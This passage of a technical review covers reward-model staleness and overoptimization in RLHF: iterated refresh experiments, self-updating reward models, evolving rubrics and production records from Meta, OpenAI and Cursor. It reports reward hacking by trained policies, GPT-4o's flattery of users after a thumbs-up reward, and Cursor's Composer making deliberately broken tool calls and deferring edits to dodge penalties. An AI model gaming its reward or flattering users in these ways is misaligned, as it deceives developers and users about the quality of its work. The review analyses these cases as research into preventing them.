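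*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the number of comparisons to the scaling law. The revised law explained 97–99% of the variation in results with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's win rates in place of gold scores. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

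A gold model is a poor substitute for people. It resembles the proxy and may share its errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues' larger reward model apparently did. If both overrate long answers, the simulation counts extra length as real quality. The gold labels in the original design also contain no noise, unlike human ones. And a gold model's preferences are fixed, so labels can't drift, which makes old labels look better than they might in practice.

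### New labels on new answers

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used this design to test the most thorough kind of refresh, with new answers, new labels and a retrained reward model. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy on the labels. They then trained the policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps, scoring its answers to 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies 70 million or 160 million. They ran one configuration with four random seeds and the rest with eight.

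In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those divergences. Each round improved the gold score the policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but for most methods the gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

Few developers would let a policy move 200 nats. Wolf and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.0001, so at that distance the penalty took only 0.02 off the reward. Ackermann and colleagues used 0.05. The collapse therefore shows how badly a frozen reward model can fail when the penalty barely restrains the policy, and a single round with a normal penalty may never move the policy that far.

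#### Keeping the old labels

The researchers compared training each new proxy on only the newest labels, on the pooled labels from all rounds, and on an equal share from every round with the total kept the same as in a single round. Pooling gave the highest gold scores. Its lead was clearest between 50 and 200 nats and had appeared by the second round.

By the fourth round, though, the pooled set was four times as large as the others, so some of its advantage must come from its size. The equal-share method controls for this. About three quarters of its labels that round came from earlier rounds, yet it did slightly better than using the newest labels alone. Old labels were evidently about as useful as new ones when the reward model was trained on both.

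One likely reason is that every policy in this comparison restarted from the same base model, so early in each run, each policy wrote the kind of answers that the first-round labels covered. Keeping the gold model constant also helped, because every old label was still correct. If a company has changed its guidelines since the first round, pooling would bring back labels that are now wrong.

Developers who have kept their old reward models but not the preference data can combine the models. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging all the proxies' scores or weights did about as well as using the latest proxy. With 160-million-parameter proxies, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or using the lowest score for each answer did almost as well as pooling the data.

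#### Policies that don't recover

Restarting the policy from the base model in every round was the safest choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. The reward model was new each time, but the policy's answers had become less varied, so further training had little to select from.

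They also tried starting each round at a point between the previous round's starting weights and its trained weights. This improved steadily on average but never quite matched restarting, and it failed to recover the most badly overoptimised seeds. A developer who plans to refresh a reward model should therefore keep the policy checkpoint from before training against the old reward model.

Average scores may not be enough to judge how much of the problem remains. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round.

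### Old labels, refitted

When new labels are too expensive, a developer can refit the reward model to the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues do this with importance weighting, which gives more weight to stored pairs that the current policy is likely to generate. They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers, refitting the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to supply the labels and evaluate the results.

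The table shows how often each policy's answers beat the datasets' reference answers, in per cent:

| Task and policy | Before training | DPO | Frozen reward model | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
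| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three seeds and the others are single runs. Refitting the reward model twice beat keeping it frozen by 9 to 28 points on summaries but by only about 3 on chatbot answers. The gain was largest where training with the frozen reward model did worse than DPO. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% with a frozen reward model to 70.4% with two refits.

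Much of this gain probably has nothing to do with the refit. At each refit, the researchers also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy, which let the policy travel further. They separated the two changes in single runs with Pythia 1B:

| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 59.6 |
| Frozen, with the value network reset | 60.0 |
| Frozen, with a moving KL reference | 67.5 |
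| Full method, one refit | 68.6 |
| Full method, two refits | 71.7 |

The value network predicts the reward the policy should expect, and resetting it is another part of the method. Moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The remaining 4.2 points are hard to distinguish from chance, since the standard deviation between seeds in the main experiment was 2.7 points for the frozen reward model and 1.7 for the full method. Simply weakening the KL penalty also helped, but didn't match the full method.

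The strength of the importance weights made no consistent difference either. Raising the flattening power $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.03 produced win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, all above the 64.4% for a frozen reward model in the same test. At the setting used in the main experiments, the weights are so flat that the retrained reward model learns from almost the same data as the original. Perhaps retraining helps mainly because the new reward model makes slightly different errors, and the policy can no longer exploit the old ones. Retraining with all weights equal would test this.

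#### Refitting on the nearest old pairs

*Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (Krishna and Sahoo, 2024) tests a cruder version of the same idea that keeps some stored pairs and drops the rest. This version doesn't need the old policy's probabilities, so it also works on public datasets. Krishna and Sahoo paused training, had the current policy answer the stored prompts, and compared the style of its answers with that of the stored ones. They then refitted the reward model on the 2,000 pairs closest in style, out of about 75,000, and resumed training. The policy was GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters.

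They chose the nearest pairs in four ways and compared the resulting policies with two others. One had a reward model trained on 2,000 random pairs, and the other had one trained on all 75,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 1,000 comparisons for each figure. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Stored answers that had to be similar | Against 2,000 random pairs, rounds 1 and 2 | Against all 75,000 pairs, rounds 1 and 2 |
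|---|---|---|
| Both | 54, 55 | 38, 41 |
| Preferred for half the pairs, rejected for half | 50, 53 | 36, 55 |
| Rejected | 53, 57 | 37, 55 |
| Preferred | 56, 59 | 40, 41 |

With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 points. In the first round, where both sides had 2,000 pairs, the nearest pairs won about 53% of the time on average, so choosing them helped slightly, but they lost clearly to the full dataset. The loss from discarding 97% of the labels outweighed the gain from picking the relevant ones, which fits with the benefit of pooling in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

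In the second-round comparison with the full dataset, two variants gained 18 or 19 points after another 2,000 pairs, while the other two gained 3 points or fewer. That looks more like unstable training than an effect of the selection rule. The prompts selected in the two rounds overlapped by 51% to 71%, so the closest stored data changed as the policy changed. The main practical advantage was speed. A round of policy training took about 1.5 hours, compared with 56 hours for the version that used all the data. Krishna and Sahoo acknowledge that they ran only two rounds, on a small model, with no human judges.

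### Updates without human labels

#### Labels from an answer checker

In mathematics and coding, a program can label new answers at almost no cost. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used such labels to update a process reward model, which scores a solution throughout, not only at the end. These models are a demanding test case because they can suffer severe reward hacking, in which the policy exploits scoring errors, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

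The method, called PRIME, gives each token $y_t$ the reward

$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the language model that serves as the reward model and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. This is the same log-ratio as in DPO. Adding up the token rewards scores the whole solution, and training pushes that total up for correct solutions and down for incorrect ones. Nobody has to label individual steps. Reinforcement learning already checks every final answer, so the labels for the update come free.

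Cui and colleagues compared three reward models for a 7-billion-parameter policy. They trained the first in advance on 500,000 solutions from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, then froze it. The second began as the same trained model but kept learning from the policy's latest solutions. The third also learned from the latest solutions, but it began as a copy of the policy with no reward training, so it initially gave every token a reward of zero.

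The fixed model was good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones at first, but its accuracy declined over about 200 steps. Both updated models became more accurate. Updating also led to a better policy, and the best policy came from the reward model that started with no reward training, ahead of the one first trained on half a million labelled solutions from other models. Cui and colleagues suspect that starting the policy and the reward model from the same weights reduces the mismatch between them.

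To measure the benefit of token-level rewards, the researchers also trained a policy with the answer checker alone. After 240 steps, it averaged 36.9% on seven benchmarks, compared with 41.0% for the policy that also had an updated reward model. Both had started at 28.8%. The researchers also tried rescoring each batch with the newly updated reward model before training the policy on it. This raised scoring accuracy but barely changed the training rewards. Apparently, a reward model can be one step out of date without much harm, just as answers can be a few steps old.

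#### Labels from the reward model itself

Ordinary conversation has no automatic answer checker, so R2M, the method Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) present in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, uses the reward model's own scores to label answers. After each training step, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt and trains the reward model to prefer the one it already scored higher. An extra loss term spreads out the scores within each group of answers. R2M also feeds the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing an answer. To save computation, R2M trains only the scoring layer and the part that processes the hidden states.

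The table gives win rates in per cent, adjusted for length on the chat tasks:

| Reward model | Chat, Qwen2.5-3B | Chat, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Trained further on stored pairs, then frozen | 22.8 | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Scoring layer updated on its own labels | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M without updates | 15.8 | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

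These figures come from one reinforcement learning algorithm, RLOO, and a second algorithm gave a similar pattern. The frozen reward model was 72.3% accurate on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Adding the untrained hidden-state component reduced accuracy to about 69%, and training raised it to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy.

Self-labelling alone gained 1.3 and 2.6 points on chat but lost 8.4 points on summaries. Ackermann and colleagues also tested an earlier method that retrains the reward model on synthetic labels for the policy's new answers. This method did worse than a frozen reward model in three of four comparisons, for example 72.8% against 80.5% on summaries with Qwen2.5. This isn't surprising, because a reward model's own labels contain no new information about what people want. If it scores lists too highly, training on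 its own labels will strengthen that bias.

R2M's larger gains must therefore come from something else. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the Llama policy's score fell from 34.5 to 25.4, below the frozen reward model's 28.4. When they removed the training on preferred and rejected answers, the policy still scored 31.5. About half of R2M's gain over the frozen reward model thus required no preference labels of any kind, only the hidden states and the term that spreads the scores. When they removed only that term, the policy scored 32.3.

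### Scoring rubrics that change during training

For long answers such as research reports, developers increasingly replace the reward model with a rubric. This is a list of criteria with weights, and a language model acting as judge marks the answer on each one. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, calculate the reward as

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, J_k(y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

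where $J_k(y)$ is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how well the answer meets criterion $k$. Bad habits get negative weights.

A rubric that a developer writes once and reuses can go out of date even if every criterion remains sensible. Reinforcement learning often compares answers to the same prompt with one another, so a criterion no longer helps to separate good answers from bad ones once all of them meet it. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that early in training, a strict rubric gives every answer a similarly low score, which also makes the answers hard to tell apart.

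Shao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports. They began with rubrics based on a web search for each question. At every training step, GPT-4.1 read several of the policy's answers and wrote new criteria that captured their strengths and weaknesses. For instance, if the policy had started copying its sources word for word, which made its citations look accurate, a new criterion could penalise that. The researchers dropped criteria on which every answer scored the same and kept the ones with the most varied scores. The original criteria stayed in use throughout.

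With fixed rubrics only, performance was up to 2 points lower on average across three benchmarks, and the gap widened as training went on. The quality of a fixed rubric mattered about as much. In 500-step tests, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 54.8 with a single general rubric, 55.6 with rubrics written without a search, and 56.7 with search-based rubrics.

Researchers disagree about how often to update a rubric. *EvoRubrics* favours updates within every training step, arguing that less frequent ones can't keep up with the policy. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object to any fixed schedule. Their method saves cases where the rubric failed and starts updating the rubric only when rewards stay near their maximum. It returns to training the policy once the rubric stops improving. The judge stays frozen throughout.

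*RubricArmor* (2026) criticises evolving rubrics because they can only respond to behaviour that the policy has already shown. The evolving approach also ties rubric writing to a particular training run. The alternative is to simulate a policy that tries to cheat the rubric, then repair the weaknesses before training begins. If this works, it would suit sweeps better, because every run could use the same repaired rubric. However, the simulation has to anticipate what real policies will do.

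### The risks of refreshing

#### A moving target

A new reward model changes what the policy writes, and those new answers may expose new errors in the reward model. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if retraining it on the answers it leads to would produce the same reward model. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge quickly to a stable model only under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a very different answer the best one. Results improved steadily over their four rounds when the policy restarted each time, but the theory doesn't guarantee further improvement.

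Retraining the reward model more often can make results worse. Ackermann and colleagues got worse results when they refitted it after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples than after every 100,000. They suspect this is because they reset the value network each time, and it then needs time to become accurate. The main versions of PRIME and R2M avoid this problem by adjusting an existing reward model slightly at every step and judging each answer against others to the same prompt, without a value network.

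#### Cost

Four rounds took Wolf and colleagues about 35 hours on one A100 chip for each seed and configuration, plus about 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. That is practical for small models and simulated labels, but with human labels, annotation would be the main expense. If a developer tested 30 settings with four rounds of 1,000 labels each, all runs could share the first round because they start from the same policy, but each would need its own labels after that. The developer would need 91,000 labels in total, compared with 1,000 for a frozen reward model. Liu and colleagues add that maintaining a reward model after deployment is a continuing expense.

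#### Scores that no longer compare

If every run updates its own reward model, a higher reward may only mean that the run's reward model gives higher scores to the same responses. The updated reward model in R2M consistently gave higher scores than the frozen one. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward didn't necessarily mean better performance on benchmarks. A developer can compare runs by evaluating them with a separate frozen scorer. That scorer will have errors too, but policies that don't train on its scores are less likely to exploit those errors.

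#### Learning from the policy it judges

The updates in PRIME are fairly safe from this problem because the labels come from an answer checker that the policy can't influence. R2M lacks this protection because its reward model learns from its own choices among the policy's answers and reads the policy's hidden states, which training can change. The policy could therefore learn to produce hidden states that score well without writing better answers. Huang and colleagues interpret the rising rewards and the larger movement away from the reference model as signs of effective training, but the same curves would appear if the policy were gradually exploiting the reward model.

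The benchmark results count against that explanation here. A separate judge also preferred the R2M policy's answers, and with R2M the Llama policy's answers were 8% shorter than with the frozen reward model. But this evidence came from outside the training loop, so a developer who watched only the training curves wouldn't have had it.

Using a weak judge is less risky than letting the judge learn from the policy. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model their policy started from. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the average benchmark score had risen 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 points with the GPT models. The judge's weights stayed fixed, so the policy couldn't gradually change the judge's standards.

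#### One refresh for the whole sweep

A developer could collect far fewer labels, and keep scores comparable, by refreshing one reward model for all the runs at once. After each round, the developer would label a few answers from every run, pool the new labels with the old ones and train a single new reward model. Every run would then restart from the base policy. With 1,000 labels per round, four rounds would need 4,000 labels instead of 91,000. Wolf and colleagues' results support both pooling and restarting, but they tested one training setup at a time. In a sweep of 30 runs, each run would supply only about 33 new pairs per round, which may be too few to correct errors that show up in only one run.

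## Records from production systems

Production systems have real users and annotators, unlike simulations with gold reward models, in which labels never drift. But developers often change the policy, the reward model, the product and the annotators' instructions within weeks of one another. When a reward signal then stops matching what people want, researchers can rarely identify the cause from the records.

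### Reward-model accuracy at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it, the last in March 2025.

The team repeatedly sampled recent conversations and asked annotators which of two replies was more engaging. After each round, the team added the new labels to the old ones and trained new reward models on the whole collection. It used these reward models to train later versions, each starting again from Llama 3.1 70B. In "static" comparisons, annotators read an existing conversation and judged the final reply. In "interactive" comparisons, they chatted with a character and judged its replies as they went.

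The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators, in per cent. The first figure in each cell is for static comparisons and the second for interactive ones.

| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
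| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

The September reward model scored 72.5% on its own batch of static comparisons but 56–58% on the next three. On interactive chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, which is chance. Retraining on all the batches restored accuracy on the newest batch and kept it on the older ones.

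This looks like a reward model becoming outdated within a month, but the size of the drop is doubtful because Nie and colleagues don't say whether they tested each reward model on pairs it had seen in training. They kept the conversations used to evaluate chat models separate from the training conversations, but don't say whether they did the same for the batches in the table.

Memorisation would produce the same pattern. Static accuracy is at least 71.5% on every batch in the reward model's training data and at most 61.9% on every later batch. The September model also did about as badly after 25 days as after 97, whereas a gradual change in answers or tastes should have lowered its accuracy over time.

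Another experiment by Nie and colleagues adds to the doubt. They had three annotators label each pair in a sample of user traffic, then split the sample into training and test pairs. Reward models of the same kind reached 59–60% on test pairs with one randomly chosen label each, and about 71% on test pairs where all three annotators agreed. If the monthly batches had one label per pair, 72.5% would be surprisingly high for unseen pairs, and 56–58% would be close to normal. If the batches contained only unanimous labels, 72.5% would be plausible.

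An earlier Meta team avoided this uncertainty in *Llama 2* (2023) by holding out 1,000 examples from every batch of labels as a test set. Their final helpfulness reward model scored 63.2% on the helpfulness test sets.

### What changed between the batches

If some of the drop at Meta is real, it could have several causes. Meta released versions 10, 11 and 12 on 30 September, 25 October and 25 November, so the policy changed between each batch and the next. Version 10 also began adding images to conversations without being asked, which may have changed what users wrote.

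The annotators' task also changed, though Nie and colleagues say they kept the guidelines largely consistent and credit this for old and new labels working well together. The specific questions for annotators changed as the product gained features and the models developed new faults. After version 12, the team also adjusted the guidelines to curb emojis, so a September label that favoured an emoji-filled reply could be wrong by late December's standards. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both answer staleness and label drift.

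A reward model can be nearly useless when the answers it was trained on differ from the answers it has to judge. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a reward model trained on answers from GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other models. It agreed with human assessors only 56% of the time on pairs of answers from the model that the developers wanted to train.

Accuracy can also fall because the answers become harder to tell apart. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's final reward model on answers from three stages of the project. It scored 74% on answers from the early models, 70% on answers that an early reward model had helped select, and 67% on answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The final reward model had trained on data from all three stages, so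 it wasn't stale, but the later answers were better and differed less from one another. Difficulty can't explain most of the drop at Meta, at least if the tests used unseen pairs, because the December reward model scored 74.2% on the same December batch on which the September model had done poorly.

A developer could separate the causes by measuring the old reward model's accuracy on three sets of pairs:

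1. Held-out pairs from September, with their original labels.
2. The same pairs, labelled again in December.
3. New answers from December's policy to September's prompts, labelled in December.

A fall between the first and second sets would measure label drift, after allowing for the disagreement found even when people repeat their judgments a few days later. A fall between the second and third would measure answer staleness plus any increase in difficulty, and testing a newly trained reward model on the third set would show how much came from difficulty.

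Meta ran one controlled test of stale prompts. From the same checkpoint, the team trained one policy on conversations with the latest model and another on conversations with earlier versions, then randomly assigned users to one of the two. The policy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% higher engagement depth (how much active users used it) and 1.6% higher engagement breadth (how regularly people used it). Both policies wrote their own final replies during training, so only the earlier part of each conversation, including replies by older models, was stale. Nie and colleagues give no error ranges and don't say how old the older prompts were. Even so, a randomised comparison is much better evidence of harm from old text than the monthly accuracy figures.

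Most of Meta's other A/B tests compared whole releases, so they can't isolate the effect of refreshing the reward model. Version 9, for example, raised engagement breadth by 1.7%, and Nie and colleagues attribute a gain of the same size to image generation.

### Version 12

Before each release, the team measured how often a reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's. In November 2024, the reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 higher in 70.7% of comparisons, the highest figure of any release, but the one trained on internal traffic did so in only 43.7%. Engagement depth then fell by 2.9%, and breadth barely changed. The description of two reward models follows a chart caption, but the main text could also mean that one reward model scored both kinds of traffic.

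| Version | Win rate, user traffic (%) | Win rate, internal traffic (%) | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2 | 49.7 | −0.4 | +3.5 |
| 9 | 53.6 | 59.4 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| 10 | 63.7 | 65.8 | +2.1 | +3.8 |
| 11 | 66.5 | 63.7 | +4.5 | +18.2 |
| 12 | 70.7 | 43.7 | +0.1 | −2.9 |
| 13 | 58.8 | 57.3 | +2.1 | +19.4 |
| 14 | 68.1 | 57.3 | +8.8 | +11.2 |
| 15 | 55.7 | 50.3 | +0.4 | +5.0 |

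Nie and colleagues blamed overoptimisation. They concluded that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a wide gap between the two win rates is a warning sign.

The 65% limit has weak support. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded it, and both brought large gains in engagement. According to the paper's text, versions 13 to 15 kept within the limits, but its results show version 14 at 68.1%. Version 12, the one failed release, had the highest win rate on user traffic, but this would happen by chance one time in eight even if win rates had nothing to do with failure. The failure was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in depth (−5.6% to −0.2%) only just excludes zero.

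The gap between the two win rates fits the record better. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other release after the launch. This rule is still drawn from one failure after the fact, but it makes sense because a real improvement should usually show up on both kinds of traffic.

Elsewhere, Nie and colleagues give a limit of 70% and suggest a different cause. They had trained models to predict whether users would, for example, continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. After version 12 they stopped using these predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose training examples. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, so a policy can raise its predicted score by flattering people. If this caused the failure, the reward was faulty from the start, and refreshing it with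 more thumbs-up data wouldn't have helped.

Limiting each release's win rate over the previous version doesn't limit how far the policy moves in total. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if each of four releases beats the one before it 60% of the time, the fourth beats the starting version about 84% of the time. Each release could look safe while the series as a whole moves the policy well outside the range where the reward model is reliable.

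### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an error that lasted through several generations of models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT began using creatures in metaphors more often, and the word "goblin" became 175% more common in its answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in the optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

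OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. One would expect about half if creature words had no effect on the reward. The figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the bonus was. But even a small bonus can make a trait common when training repeatedly builds on earlier results, as in the example where a trait's odds double every round.

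The reward applied only when the policy was using the Nerdy personality, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. A developer who checked only the answers with that personality would have missed much of the reward's effect.

The habit of mentioning creatures also spread through reused outputs. Reinforcement learning produced answers with creatures in them, and some of the model-written answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

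OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the habit.

The case shows how a later model can inherit an error through reused outputs. This is a different problem from a stale label, and OpenAI does not say that it stored and reused the reward's scores. OpenAI also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 trained with the faulty reward, so the model could have learned the habit from the old answers, the reward or both. Separating these effects would require training one model on filtered data with the old reward and another on unfiltered data without it.

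The case also shows why fixing a reward may not be enough. Answers with the error remain in any fine-tuning dataset that already contains them, so the developer has to find and filter the text, or at least rescore it with the corrected reward model before reusing it.

### User feedback as a reward

A control group helps only if the developer measures the right outcome. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

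OpenAI's offline evaluations and a small A/B test both produced good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the positive results and launched the update, then began rolling it back three days later. Users may well have liked the new model, as the A/B test indicated, but the test couldn't detect that this was partly because the model told them what they wanted to hear.

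Very fresh data doesn't solve this problem. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to the model's work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Cursor trains each checkpoint on answers from the previous checkpoint, or one very close to it, and on users' reactions to those answers. Jackson and colleagues expect that training on older answers would make overoptimisation more likely.

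Composer still learned to exploit two faults in the reward:

- Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, which spared it the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

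In both cases the answers and user feedback were only hours old, and the rules that turned behaviour into rewards were at fault. Refreshing answers and labels every five hours gave Composer frequent opportunities to exploit those rules. It also gave the developers current usage figures where they could notice the problem, but they still had to change the reward.

In A/B tests, Cursor's training raised the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These figures support the method as a whole, but they don't show how much the five-hour schedule contributed, because Cursor didn't compare the method with the same training on older data.

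### How often developers update reward models

Regular updates to preference data are almost as old as RLHF for chatbots. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic refreshed their answers, labels and reward models roughly every week. They used their best policies to collect new comparisons from crowdworkers, added these to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They also had crowdworkers talk to several checkpoints at once to keep the answers varied.

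They also ran a rare controlled test of refreshing preference data, with humans judging the results. They trained two policies, each using a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons. For the first policy, all the comparisons were of early models' answers. For the second, they were split equally between early answers, answers selected by a reward model and answers from newer policies. The other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the benefit didn't come from having more labels. But the test changed the answers and the labels together, and it compared only one training run of each kind.

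The Llama 2 team collected labels in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. They warned that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when it isn't trained on answers from the latest version, so they gathered new comparisons before each round of training.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that production systems rarely go through RLHF in a single pass and that developers keep updating the preference data and reward models, but it gives no figures. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year but did not say how often it retrained the reward models behind them.

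*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, collects no new human labels and does not update its reward model. It takes prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, has the policy write new answers, and scores them with a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. It also adds a length penalty and tracks the reward on a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard v2, during training. The released model is a checkpoint from iteration 29 of a single run. A frozen reward model is less risky in a short run than in a long series of releases that all use it.

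| Account | What the developers refreshed | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Answers, labels and reward model | About every week |
| *Llama 2* | Answers, labels and reward model | Labels every week, reward models as data arrived |
| Nie and colleagues | Answers, labels and reward model | Every 25 to 41 days, going by the dates of the batches |
| Jackson and colleagues | Answers and user feedback | As often as every five hours |
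| *Rufus-Air* | Answers only | During training, with a frozen reward model |

Cursor refreshes its data even faster for Tab, its model for suggesting code as people type. Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. It can do this because users accept or reject suggestions as they work. A company that pays annotators to compare long answers can't get labels that quickly.

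Computation is another limit. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) notes that more frequent refreshes bring larger improvements, but that training new reward models and policies from scratch each time becomes impractical. The paper's alternative is to adjust the existing models slightly as each batch of labels arrives.

Developers also have to decide what to do with old labels. The Llama 2 team kept even public datasets of other models' answers, because it saw no harm from the data and hoped the data would make the reward model harder to exploit. Nie and colleagues trained each reward model on all the batches collected so far. Both choices are consistent with the simulations in which pooling labels from all rounds worked best.

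Reusing old answers can also preserve abilities. Llama 2's third RLHF version was trained only on answers from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. The team fixed this by bringing back the answers with the highest reward-model scores from all earlier versions. This could also have brought back a habit like the goblins if the reward model had scored it highly.

DPO gives teams more reason to discard old pairs, because it trains the policy directly on the stored answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for DPO on the image-reading version of Llama 3, the team kept only recent batches of human labels. They dropped batches whose answers had become too unlike the current policy's, for example after a change of base model. Following that rule requires a record of which model wrote each stored answer.

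## Audits and versioning of published preference datasets

Researchers who download a public preference dataset have only the information its makers saved, while a company that collects its own labels can look up which of its models wrote a stored answer. Many researchers also train on the same few datasets. UltraFeedback, released in 2023, is one of the most popular. Some of its labels were wrong at release, and three years later it can still be hard to tell whether a given paper trained on the incorrect labels.

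### Two kinds of score in UltraFeedback

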